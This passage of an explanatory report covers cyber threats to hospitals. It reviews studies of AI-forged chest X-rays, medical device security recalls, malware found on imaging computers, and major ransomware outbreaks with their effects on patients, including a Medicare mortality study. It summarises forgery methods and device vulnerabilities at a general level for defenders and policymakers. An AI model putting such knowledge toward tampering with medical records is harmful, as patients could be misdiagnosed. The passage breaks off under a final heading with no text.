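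A wholly invented image would also be a poor substitute for a patient's real one because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a radiologist can compare it with the patient's history and earlier images. The ribs, the outline of the heart and any old fractures should match. An attacker would do better to start from the patient's own scan if the radiologist has access to that history.

### What newer image editors have changed

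In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a real starting image helps. They prompted two general-purpose commercial image models to produce chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, pneumonia, fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung. Half of the prompts contained only a written description, while the other half also included a normal X-ray from a real person of the same sex and similar age.

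Four radiologists with four to 20 years' experience judged 1,280 synthetic X-rays and 320 real ones, one at a time. They recognised 56% of the synthetic images made from text alone, but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray, and 30% of those when the more convincing of the two models made them. A real starting image supplies believable bones, background texture and grain, so the model has less to generate. Synthetic images of collapsed lungs were the easiest to recognise, perhaps because the models rendered the fine line at the lung's edge poorly.

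The readers wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic, a rate that would produce too many false alarms for a hospital to rely on radiologists to detect forgeries. If 100 of every 100,000 X-rays in a hospital were forgeries based on real images, then at the rates in this study, radiologists would catch 34 of them and raise about 7,600 false alarms, or more than 220 for every forgery they found. The rates in a hospital could be quite different, because 80% of the images in the study were synthetic, which may have made the readers more suspicious. Wang and colleagues expect a "synthetic" verdict to be less reliable where forgeries are rare.

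Radiologists detected forgeries much better when they could compare them with real X-rays. The researchers showed each radiologist the forgeries they had missed, each next to a real X-ray of the same disease, and the radiologists picked out the synthetic one 79% of the time for one model and 84% for the other. They improved partly because the task was easier, since they knew that exactly one of the two was fake and would have been right half the time by guessing. Clinicians rarely have such a matched pair, although an earlier X-ray of the same patient might serve a similar purpose.

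Newer image-editing models have also widened the range of diseases that someone could forge. The CT-GAN researchers had to train specialised models on scans in which radiologists had already marked the nodules. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten editing models that follow written instructions to build a collection for training a forgery detector. It includes 30,000 images with an added lesion and 30,000 with a lesion removed, covering 19 conditions in chest X-rays, brain MRI and photographs of the retina. They report that the best models can make subtle changes while largely preserving the anatomy and look of the original scan. Another AI model checked the edits while the team refined its instructions, so the size of the collection is better evidence of how easily people can now make forgeries than of how many would get past a radiologist.

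Forged scans have probably become more realistic since 2019, but the studies don't allow a direct measurement. CT-GAN deceived radiologists in almost every blind reading, which leaves little room for a higher score, and later experiments tested different things on different kinds of image. The drop in the skill needed to forge scans is clearer. Wang and colleagues made forgeries that radiologists missed two times out of three, using models that anyone can pay to use.

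All three 2026 forgery studies used single flat images. Wang and colleagues also exported their X-rays from the hospital's system and cropped them to squares, so the radiologists did not see them as they would in a clinical viewer. A CT scan is harder to forge because a false nodule must keep a consistent shape across neighbouring slices. In RSNA's press release on the X-ray study, Tordjman calls synthetic CT and MRI scans "the logical next step". CT-GAN had already altered small regions of a CT scan seven years earlier, so the step he describes is generating whole three-dimensional scans with widely available tools.

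People who already have a copy of a scan can most easily use an image editor to alter it. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that a patient could edit a personal X-ray to support an insurance claim, and Tordjman has warned of lawsuits based on a fabricated fracture. Malware that altered scans inside a hospital would still need a way into the network and enough time to change an image before the radiologist opened it.

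## Has malware changed clinical results in real hospitals?

The forgery experiments used copies of scans and did not affect any patient's treatment. Evidence from working hospitals consists mostly of vulnerabilities disclosed by manufacturers and regulators, plus a few discoveries of malware on imaging computers. None of the recalls, warnings and news reports described below confirms that malware changed a patient's image, reading or recommendation. They are only a sample of the public record, so a confirmed case may exist elsewhere, and many hospitals may have no good way to detect such a change.

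### The two Centricity recalls

Centricity Universal Viewer is a GE HealthCare program that displays mammograms and other medical images. GE began correcting it in 2025 and again in 2026 because exposed login details might have let someone change patient data. The FDA lists both corrections as recalls, a term that covers repairs as well as removals. Hospitals could keep using the viewer while GE corrected it.

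The first recall began on 19 February 2025. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare* (2025), an attacker could identify the login credentials for service accounts, use them to enter the system and potentially manipulate patient data. The flaw, which the FDA attributed to software design, also affected three related GE products: PACS-IW, Radiology RA600 and Cardiology CA1000. GE's first letter told hospitals to secure their networks and to add safeguards, such as an encrypted connection, when using the system outside those networks. GE sent instructions for changing the passwords on 13 May, almost 12 weeks after the recall began.

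The four units listed in that FDA record are not the total, because the record covers only one of the product lines. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1486-2025*, a page built from FDA data, shows a separate record for Cardiology CA1000.

The second recall began on 30 January 2026 because the viewer could expose ordinary users' credentials on the workstation where they logged in. Someone who obtained them might be able to manipulate data or make the system unavailable. The FDA again gave software design as the cause and split the recall by software version. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026) covers 797 units of version 6.0, and a second FDA record with the same title covers 40 units of version 5.0. Iversen (2026), in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*, reports 1,568 units of version 7.0, which brings the total to 2,405.

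GE asked hospitals to secure their workstations and, where possible, to have users log in through the hospital's central account system. It promised to correct every affected product free of charge. Hospitals that could not use central accounts had to contact GE for temporary measures.

Both recalls are Class 2, the middle of the FDA's three classes. The HIPAA Journal's *FDA Issues Recall Notice for GE HealthCare Centricity Universal Viewer* explains that a Class 2 flaw might cause temporary or reversible harm, with only a remote probability of serious harm. GE found the 2026 flaw during its routine testing. The company told the journal that nobody had reported unauthorised access to patient data and an attacker would need physical access to the workstation.

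The need for physical access makes a mass attack much less likely, although hospital workstations are often in shared rooms that many people pass through. The lack of reports is less reassuring, because an intruder who logs in with a radiologist's real credentials looks like the radiologist in the system's records, so there may be nothing unusual to report.

The FDA's summaries of these recalls also include no request that hospitals check whether someone had already used the credentials or altered stored data. GE did ask hospitals to review past readings in another recall, which was unrelated to attackers. That recall began on 16 January 2026, two weeks before the second Centricity recall, and concerned a browser-based version of the same viewer. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare* (2026), a design fault could cause the patient information on the screen not to match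 the images. GE told hospitals to review every study that staff had read with the faulty feature and confirm that staff had looked at the right patient's images. The recall covered 250 units in the United States and more than 30 other countries.

Malware in a viewer could pair an image with the wrong name. In this case an ordinary programming fault could do the same, and a hospital that found a single mismatched scan would have had good reason to suspect a software fault before an attack.

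### CT scanners, patient monitors and a heart pump

Other recent recalls and warnings concern equipment closer to the patient. In March 2026 GE began correcting a security flaw in AW Server, software that turns scans into three-dimensional views. The flaw affects a subscription version that works with some of GE's Revolution CT scanners. *Class 2 Device Recall Revolution Ascend* (FDA, 2026) covers 25 scanners of one model, and *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) reports 24 of another. The FDA has at least one more record for the same flaw. GE planned to disable the vulnerable method of logging in to the server through the scanner, then update the scanner's software. It said it had received no reports of injuries or unauthorised access.

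Until the first fix, GE told users to check any measurement made on a three-dimensional or thick-slab view against the original two-dimensional slices, as the scanner's manual already warned them to do. Doctors depend on such measurements to tell whether a nodule has grown. The FDA doesn't say in its summary that an attacker could falsify them, but GE's advice would help if one did, as long as the slices were genuine.

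The July 2026 recall of Portrait Core, software for a GE system that monitors patients' vital signs, is harder to assess. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait Core* (2026) lists 11 units, in Michigan and six countries outside the US, and gives the reason only as a "Security Vulnerability". GE let hospitals keep using the system while following their own security policies and its security manual.

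Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, write that the Portrait Core flaw could give an intruder privileged access and disrupt monitoring or alarms. That would be serious, because nurses may take a silent monitor as a sign that the patient is well. But the FDA record they cite contains no such detail, and most of the authors work for MediTechSafe, which sells medical device security. The claim may be correct but needs a better source.

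The same paper describes an FDA alert of October 2025 about the Automated Impella Controller, Abiomed's bedside console for a small pump that supports a failing heart. Like the recalls, the alert concerned vulnerabilities. An attacker with network or physical access could take control of the device or make the pump stop unexpectedly. This is more dangerous than a false measurement on a screen, and it shows that attacks on integrity can harm a patient without first misleading a clinician.

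In January 2025 the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about the CMS8000, a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec and also sold under other names. CISA found that the monitor could send patient data to a fixed internet address and accept files from it, and called this a backdoor, or hidden way in. The FDA said that an unauthorised person might be able to control the monitor remotely, but that it knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths.

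Researchers at the security company Claroty disagreed about the motive. They concluded that careless design was more likely than a deliberate backdoor, because Contec's manual openly gave the same address for setting up a central monitoring station. The manufacturer's intentions matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to trust it, but less to a patient in intensive care, since a monitor that accepts unchecked files could show a false heart rate whether or not anyone intended the flaw.

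### Malware on computers used for imaging

In 2018 the security company Symantec reported that a group it named Orangeworm had infected computers at healthcare organisations in several countries with malware. Some of these computers had software for operating X-ray and MRI scanners. Symantec thought the likely motive was corporate espionage, and it did not report any altered images.

In February 2025 Forescout, another security company, described 29 malicious files that posed as Philips software for viewing DICOM images. Each installed programs that let an attacker control the computer, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency. Forescout thought the victims were probably patients trying to view their own scans, and warned that an infected laptop could carry the malware into a hospital.

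Hospitals regularly receive files from outside, which makes this route plausible. Patients seeking a second opinion, for example, often bring discs of old scans to the radiology department. In Keen's *Radiology vs. ransomware*, Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist at the US hospital group AdventHealth, cautions that staff should never load the contents of USB drives or image CDs into a hospital's system without checking them carefully first.

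These discoveries are stronger evidence than a recall because someone had put malware on the machines, but they don't show that it changed a result. The Orangeworm malware and the fake viewers gave attackers a great deal of control over a computer, perhaps enough to alter what it displayed, but their known functions were spying, theft and making money. But analysts usually want to know how malware spreads and what it steals, and would not necessarily compare the images on an infected machine with the originals.

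Patel and colleagues mention another real incident, at a manufacturer. In August 2026, Boston Scientific reported a cyber incident that disrupted new activations of remote monitoring for certain heart-rhythm devices. They say the incident delayed a service and did not falsify any readings, so it was a failure of availability, like the hospital outages that ransomware causes.

### A Polish headline about hijacked equipment

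On 19 November 2026, the Polish news site PCh24.pl published *Hakerzy przejmują kontrolę nad aparaturą medyczną. Cyberataki na szpitale trwają* ("Hackers are taking control of medical equipment. Cyberattacks on hospitals continue"). The article names no device that hackers controlled and no patient whom they affected, so it gives no specific example of what the recalls warn of.

PCh24.pl cites an article by Michał Duszczyk in the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* as its source. The passages it quotes are about attacks on hospitals that block records, disrupt diagnosis and threaten access to medicines. According to those passages, ransomware hit a Polish healthcare provider every six days at the peak in March. Duszczyk names two medical centres as proof that the threat is real, but in the quoted text he doesn't say that anyone took over equipment at either. The headline about hackers controlling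 equipment therefore seems to present a possibility as something that is already happening.

The PCh24.pl article reports that hackers attacked a blood bank and caused an error in the programs that supervise the temperature of the blood. Blood that gets too warm can become unsafe, so a program that wrongly showed a normal temperature could lead staff to give a patient spoiled blood. That would be a result-altering attack outside radiology. But the article doesn't identify the blood bank, give a date, or specify whether the programs showed a false temperature or stopped working. An investigator could quickly find out which from the blood bank's records, but until someone does, the story is an unconfirmed lead.

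### What AI found in Epic's records system

Epic, a Wisconsin company, supplies the electronic health record (EHR) systems of many large US hospitals. Hook (2026), in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System*, reports that Epic searched for security flaws that year using Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and found that intruders could potentially get at patients' health data without detection. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, announced that the company had paused some product development to fix the flaws.

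The search did not establish whether an intruder could change a record. Christopher Rowland, a *New York Times* reporter who covered the story, raised that concern. He imagined hackers deleting penicillin allergies from thousands of patients' records without leaving a trace. The hospital would then have a deadly risk in its files and not know where it was. No one has said that this happened.

Some hospitals would probably notice an attack on that scale. Nurses routinely ask about allergies on admission, and it would look odd if many patients reported a penicillin allergy that wasn't in their records. The danger would be greatest when patients can't answer, such as when someone arrives unconscious with a severe infection, or when the malware changes only a handful of records.

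Patel and colleagues, relying on a separate news report, say the findings included weaknesses in audit trails, the logs that show who opened or changed a record and when. Hospitals depend on these logs to investigate suspected intrusions. If an intruder can avoid leaving an entry, a clean log no longer shows that the record is unchanged, and the hospital would have to compare the record with another copy, such as a backup or the laboratory's own.

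Epic's size makes such flaws matter more. It had nearly 44% of the US market for acute-care records systems in 2025, according to figures Hook cites from the research firm KLAS. Rahul Gomes, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire, told Hook that a large company can afford the best models for finding flaws, but an attacker who gets into a platform shared by so many hospitals could do damage at all of them. He also said that hospitals can't shut down a records system for an hour to update it, as a bank might.

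Epic's chief security officer confirmed in Fierce Healthcare's *More tidbits from Epic UGM* that the company had joined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. The HIPAA Journal's *AI Analysis Identifies 38 Flaws in OpenEMR Platform* describes a similar search, in which the company AISLE used AI to find 38 previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free records system that more than 100,000 healthcare providers use. Two of them had the highest possible severity score. Such searches will keep finding many flaws in clinical software, but the number found mainly reflects how hard someone looked and does not indicate how many records anyone has altered.

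### How much does the lack of reported cases prove?

Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Keen that "no published data exists on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically". He added that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, around when US departments went digital. Without published data, nobody outside the field can check that rate. Chen was talking about successful attacks of every kind, including ransomware. His statement is good evidence that nobody publishes a count for radiology, but it doesn't show how many attacks there have been.

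Whether silence is reassuring depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. Staff would have to notice the false result, investigators would have to trace it to malware, and someone would have to publish the finding:

chance that an attack becomes public = chance of noticing × chance of tracing × chance of publishing

Suppose, for illustration, that staff notice altered results in a fifth of attacks, investigators trace a quarter of those to malware, and hospitals publish a fifth of the traced cases. Then 1% of attacks (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2) would become public. The chance of hearing about no attacks would be about 61% if there had been 50 (0.99^50), but less than 1% if there had been 500. So even with very poor detection, the absence of public cases would be decent evidence against hundreds of attacks but weak evidence against a few dozen.

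Unlike malware that alters results, ransomware displays a demand for payment, so the victim knows about the attack. If half of all ransomware attacks became public, the chance that ten of them would all stay secret would be about one in a thousand. There is little reason to think altered results would make the news in the same way, although people who are used to hearing about ransomware may expect them to.

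Each of the three chances could well be low. A false reading from malware would look much like those that faulty sensors already produce. Tracing the cause depends on logs, which may be incomplete, and on someone deciding to look. Even a published case may be impossible to pick out in the statistics. Keen reports that the FBI counted 182 data breaches and 460 ransomware attacks in US healthcare in 2025. An intrusion that changed a scan might be among those breaches, but readers couldn't tell from the total.

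There are also reasons to think such attacks really are rare. Criminals can make money from ransomware without knowing any medicine, but secretly changing a stranger's scan earns them nothing unless someone pays them to do it. Widespread tampering would leave clinical evidence, such as a run of biopsies that find no cancer. Elzer and colleagues' decoy archive attracted few attacks on its medical functions, although it held no records of real patients whom someone might want to harm.

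This evidence makes frequent, large-scale tampering unlikely. A single altered scan aimed at one patient could still go unnoticed, because it would produce only one puzzling case and doctors see puzzling cases every week.

Hospitals could reduce this guesswork by comparing archived scans with separate copies. If a hospital checked 3,000 randomly chosen scans and found no unexplained differences, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand had changed since the separate copies were made. A hospital that uses the scanner's own copy for this comparison has to check soon after the scan. At the SIIM meeting that Keen covered, James Whitfill, a physician and executive at the Arizona hospital group HonorHealth, said that most scanners delete images automatically once their storage is full.

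## What happened in the major hospital ransomware outbreaks?

Hospital ransomware is much better documented publicly than malware that alters results, partly because governments have investigated some of the worst cases. In the outbreaks that investigators have described in most detail, malware infected some scanners and laboratory machines. Many others still worked normally but were hard or impossible to use, because staff had disconnected them or because the systems that send them instructions and deliver their results were down.

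### WannaCry in the English health service, 2017

On Friday 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began locking Windows computers around the world. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog on how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Many NHS computers had the flaw that WannaCry used, although the attackers had not specifically targeted the NHS.

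William Smart, the chief information officer for health and social care in England, wrote *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018) for the government. He thought WannaCry was more likely to have come in through a computer that exposed a flawed Windows file-sharing service to the internet than through someone opening a malicious email, as many people had assumed at first.

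WannaCry then spread by itself between computers with the same flaw, including over the broadband network that connected all NHS sites in England. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch, a mechanism in the malware that stopped it from locking more devices. Of the 34 hospital trusts that WannaCry infected, 29 were in the North or the Midlands and East. NHS England, which coordinated the response, believes this is partly because WannaCry reached those regions earlier in the day, before the researcher acted.

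WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals or other services, such as ambulances. Of the disrupted trusts, 46 had not reported an infection. Some of these had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative, because no central advice had reached them in time. Others shared records with an infected trust and lost access when that trust shut down its systems. The auditors note that some of the 46 did have a few infected devices. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices and eight other organisations.

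By 19 May, NHS England had identified 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of all such equipment. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in, for which Microsoft no longer issued fixes. Hospitals could not update the scanners themselves because the manufacturers managed the software. NHS England and NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body, told the auditors that manufacturers' support was often poor.

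The count of 1,220 leaves out equipment that staff disconnected to protect it. A disconnected scanner can often still take images, but some trusts could not send MRI results to clinicians in other parts of the hospital. Smart also describes cases where a diagnostic device worked normally but staff could not view its X-rays or blood results because the viewing software was on an infected or quarantined computer. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much imaging and testing hospitals lost. A radiology department can lose nearly all its MRI capacity, even if no scanner is infected, when nobody can open the images.

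Without records and test results, hospitals cancelled appointments and operations. Five of them could not treat some emergency patients, who had to travel further. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May. That figure excluded follow-up appointments, so it estimated a total of about 19,494 from the usual ratio of follow-ups to first appointments (roughly 1.8 to one). At least 139 patients had urgent appointments for suspected cancer cancelled. Nobody counted the cancelled GP appointments or the diverted ambulances.

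Staff wrote on paper and shared information on personal phones, including through WhatsApp. Many trusts had lost their email or switched it off, which made it hard for national bodies to reach them. NHS England and NHS Digital emailed every trust on 14 May to advise against paying the ransom, but some trusts did not receive the email. As far as the government knows, no NHS organisation paid.

The emergency lasted a week. By Tuesday 16 May, only two hospitals were still diverting patients. By Wednesday, IT staff had reinstalled and patched the systems of 95% of the infected GP practices. NHS England declared the incident over on Friday 19 May. Staff had to type the information they had recorded on paper into the computer systems.

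NHS Digital told the auditors that trusts could have protected themselves with relatively simple measures. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, and NHS Digital had urged trusts to install it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported at the time, so unsupported software was not the main problem. Infected trusts tended to be large, and some told the auditors that they found it difficult to combine IT systems after a merger and to run many versions of Windows at once.

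The National Audit Office also found that the health service had not prepared well. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and found that none passed, but had no power to make them improve. The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally. On the day, it was unclear who was in charge, and some local organisations reported the attack to the police.

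### The Irish health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. On 18 March 2021 someone using an HSE computer opened a malicious spreadsheet that had arrived by email. The antivirus software on that computer had gone more than a year without an update, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE commissioned. The attackers spent the next eight weeks inside the network, then set off the Conti ransomware at 1 a.m. on 14 May.

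WannaCry had spread automatically, but people directed the Irish attack. They took over accounts with administrator privileges, copied data, and broke into HSE servers and seven hospitals in the week before they set off the ransomware. The HSE did not open an investigation despite several warnings. One hospital found malicious activity on 10 May, another alerted the HSE on 12 May, and the HSE's antivirus provider emailed its security team on 13 May.

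The Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital in Dublin faced the same attackers and kept damage to a minimum. Both had monitoring that detected the intruders in time to act, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

The attackers spent eight weeks in the HSE's network, and on 12 and 13 May they browsed folders and opened files on its systems. PwC describes their aims as disruption, theft and ransom, but an intruder with the same access and a different aim might have changed records instead.

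The network had few internal barriers, so staff could easily reach the programs they needed, but the attackers could also move around easily. To contain the damage, the HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network, which had more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 sites, from the internet. HSE managers said the attackers had encrypted 80% of its systems, so the shutdown also disabled some that still worked.

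The attackers did not target medical devices, and PwC thinks the harm could have been far worse if they had. Hospitals could still take X-rays and other images, but the national imaging system was offline, so staff could not view a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital.

Laboratories also lost the computer and phone systems around their equipment. In *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*, Loretta O'Grady describes the effect on a Dublin laboratory that screens newborns' blood. The laboratory's information system went down with the national site that hosted it, and staff lost email and networked phones. Blood tests took longer across the country.

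Radiotherapy stopped at all five public centres. Linear accelerators, the machines that deliver most radiotherapy, need a plan that specifies where to aim and how much radiation to give. They get the plan from an oncology information system and could not treat anyone while that system was offline. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that the shutdown interrupted treatment for 513 patients. Some simpler X-ray treatment machines that did not depend on the network kept working.

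The radiotherapy centres kept their records electronically, so without them staff did not know which patients were in the middle of treatment, how many sessions they had received, or how to phone them. The HSE used the national media to ask patients to call new helplines. Staff asked callers how many sessions they had completed, contacted their family doctors, and searched confidential waste bins for paperwork. Some patients went to private hospitals, which had to scan them again and draw up new treatment plans.

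A gap in radiotherapy can make it less effective against some fast-growing cancers, so physicists calculated how much extra radiation each patient needed to make up for the delay. After reopening, the centres treated patients six days a week, which kept the extra doses low. Many patients needed about 2 gray extra, which staff commonly gave as one more session. Making up for the delay was harder for patients who had been close to the end of their treatment.

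Chemotherapy continued with little disruption because Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationwide. PwC found that services that relied on paper records were probably the best equipped to cope, but took this as a sign of how much the health service still had to modernise.

The HSE refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million. The attackers released a decryption key anyway on 20 May, and the HSE's technical advisers confirmed the next day that it worked. The HSE had decrypted about 47% of its servers by 14 June. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, it had decrypted all of them, and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications were running again.

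The HSE prioritised radiology, diagnostics, maternity and cancer care, according to *A resilient workforce*, a study of how staff responded. All five radiotherapy centres were treating patients again by 30 May. But Flavin and colleagues report that it took four months to get consistent access to the imaging archive, and until then staff had to plan treatments from scans copied onto discs.

Recovery would probably have taken much longer without the attackers' key. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time, and PwC thinks it highly likely that some backup data would have stayed encrypted without it. Even with the key, the HSE could not recover everything. Staff had also spent weeks writing notes on paper without the computer prompts that normally remind them what to record. The Comptroller and Auditor General warns that they may have left out some clinical information,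 so the attack may have made patients' records less complete as well as unavailable.

The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, not counting staff time or the costs of independently run public hospitals. The HSE first estimated that improving its security would cost almost €657 million over seven years.

PwC found that the HSE had neglected security for years. It had the equivalent of about 15 full-time cybersecurity staff in a health service with 130,000 employees, and no single senior manager was responsible for security. Its emergency plans covered bad weather, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, but they all depended on working computers.

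The HSE also had more than 30,000 computers running Windows 7, which was by then out of general support. This was partly because the HSE had to upgrade the national medical imaging system before those computers could move to Windows 10. In 2018, internal auditors had found imaging servers running an even older version of Windows, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2015.

### Synnovis and Elekta, two attacks on suppliers

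Hospitals can lose a clinical service even when there is no malware on their own networks. Synnovis runs laboratory tests for hospitals and GP practices in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, a ransomware attack by a criminal group called Qilin disabled most of its IT systems. The worst affected hospitals belonged to two large trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'.

The laboratories could still test urgent samples, but they had lost the systems that normally send results to the wards. Staff had to print the results and carry them, or read them out over the phone, so the laboratories could do far fewer tests.

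Blood transfusion was especially hard to manage because hospitals could not match donated blood to patients as quickly as usual. They used more type O, which is safe for most people, so NHS Blood and Transplant, which supplies hospitals across England, appealed for more type O donors. In total, the two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England, and disruption continued into the autumn.

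The attack reportedly caused 170 incidents of patient harm, through cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, cite these figures in a review of research on such attacks. King's College Hospital confirmed the death in June 2025. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

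By comparison, NHS organisations reported no harm to patients from WannaCry, although it disrupted far more hospitals. WannaCry ended much sooner, which probably explains part of the difference. But NHS England relied on trusts to report any harm through their usual channels during a week when many had no working email. A patient whose condition worsened months after a cancelled appointment might never have appeared in those reports.

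In April 2021, an attack on a cloud system run by Elekta, a Swedish maker of radiotherapy equipment, stopped treatment at several providers in the United States. Flavin and colleagues summarise one American radiotherapy department's account of a matching attack, though they do not name the company. The target was a "record and verify" system, which stores each patient's treatment plan, checks the machine's settings against it and records the dose. The attackers did not compromise the treatment machines, but staff could not use them normally without the system. The department had a backup plan and restarted treatment fairly quickly, but took four and a half weeks to return to full operation.

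### The University of Mississippi Medical Center, 2026

On 19 February 2026, ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC), which runs hospitals and 35 clinics. It compromised the centre's IT network and Epic records system, according to Michigan Public's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026), an NPR report on the first two days. The report does not explain how the attackers got in.

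UMMC took all its systems offline as a precaution until it could test them. LouAnn Woodward, who leads the centre, compared this to stopping a patient's bleeding. As in Ireland, the shutdown probably limited the damage but also disabled systems that the attackers may never have reached.

The hospitals and emergency departments stayed open, and staff kept records on paper. UMMC closed all 35 clinics and cancelled appointments, including chemotherapy and elective procedures, but tried to continue the most time-sensitive care. The attackers had contacted the hospital by the first day. On the second day, Woodward said "the extent and the scope of the intrusion is still not fully understood", and she could not say when services would return. The FBI sent extra staff to help.

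The NPR report does not mention any infected scanners, analysers or monitors. With every system offline, these devices would have lost their connection to patient records whether or not malware had reached them. A bedside monitor can usually still show a heart rate without that connection, but a nurse has to write it down.

Research on other attacks often has the same gap. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of attacks on healthcare in 13 countries. They list anaesthetic machines, patient and fetal monitors, digital radiology and laboratory services among hospitals' losses, but do not separate infected machines from disconnected ones. The difference matters for recovery because a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to repair an infected scanner, but can reconnect a clean one as soon as the network is safe.

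The same review describes an attack on a hospital in Dax, France, that disabled the digital tracking of sterilised surgical instruments. Many of the instruments may still have been sterile, but staff could not verify which ones by looking at them, so the hospital cancelled operations.

### How many attacks are there now?

The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US healthcare in 2025, more than on any other critical infrastructure sector. Critical manufacturing came second with 355, according to John Riggi's Think Global Health article *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. These counts include only attacks reported to the FBI, so the true numbers are probably higher. Manufacturers may also be less willing than hospitals to report an attack, which would make the gap between the two sectors look bigger than it is.

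In the European Union, at least 289 cybersecurity incidents affected healthcare providers in 2024, more than in any other essential sector, according to a European Commission report cited by Keen. The report also estimates that ransomware accounted for 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care. That percentage can't be applied to all 289 incidents, because some may not have disrupted care. The European total can't be compared directly with the FBI's 460, since it covers a different year and includes incidents other than ransomware.

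Neither count reflects the size of an attack. The attack on Synnovis, which disrupted several hospitals and many GP practices, would count as one, the same as an attack on a small clinic. A year with fewer attacks could therefore be worse for patients if one of them hit a large supplier.

Neprash and colleagues, cited by Straw and colleagues, found that attacks on healthcare more than doubled between 2016 and 2021. Riggi writes that the problem is getting worse as criminals and governments start to use AI to find software flaws and develop malware faster.

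In October 2026, a health system in New Mexico cancelled clinic appointments and sent ambulances elsewhere after a "cybersecurity incident", according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026), an Associated Press story. The incident involved a claimed theft of patient and employee data and may or may not have included ransomware. Level 1 trauma centres treat the most severe injuries, and New Mexico has only one, so the diverted ambulances could not go to an equivalent hospital in the state.

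## How much harm have hospital ransomware attacks done to patients?

Counts of cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances show how far an attack disrupted care, but not whether patients died or became sicker. The strongest evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which linked 74 ransomware attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It found that patients already in a hospital when an attack began were more likely to die there.

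This result wasn't certain in advance. Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, told the podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that a lot of American medical care doesn't make patients healthier. Getting slightly less of it during an attack might therefore not have harmed them.

### How the Medicare study isolated the effect of an attack

A simple comparison of attacked hospitals with all others would be misleading. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that attacked hospitals were larger, more often profitable and more likely to provide trauma and emergency care. Such hospitals may have different death rates even without an attack.

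Neprash and colleagues therefore combined two comparisons. Within each attacked hospital, they compared patients who were still there when the attack began with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and whose stay had already ended. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker, because healthier people go home sooner. To allow for this, the researchers worked out the same gap, on the same dates, at hospitals that were not under attack:

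extra deaths = gap at attacked hospitals − gap at comparison hospitals

About 28 of every 1,000 patients died at the comparison hospitals and 40 at the attacked ones, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, a difference of 12 deaths per 1,000 before any adjustment for patients' health. Adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics raised the difference only slightly, to 13, so differences between the two groups of patients are unlikely to explain the result.

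The researchers used two sets of comparison hospitals. The first were similar hospitals in the same state but a different region, so that they would not be taking in the attacked hospital's patients. The second were hospitals that ransomware hit at least five weeks later.

Suppose that ransomware hit one hospital in March and another in October. In March, the second hospital's computers still worked, but it already had whatever size, finances or weak security would later make it a victim. If chance largely decided which hospital was hit first, the difference in their deaths in March is probably due to the attack. To check whether the timing was largely chance, the researchers tested whether ten hospital characteristics, including admissions and death rate, predicted the week of the attack, and found that none did.

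Hospitals attacked later are not a perfect comparison either. Most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021, so later victims are harder to find for many of them, and the researchers therefore preferred the same-state hospitals. But the two comparison groups have different weaknesses and produced nearly the same result, which makes a causal interpretation much more convincing.

### Thirteen or fourteen extra deaths per 1,000 patients

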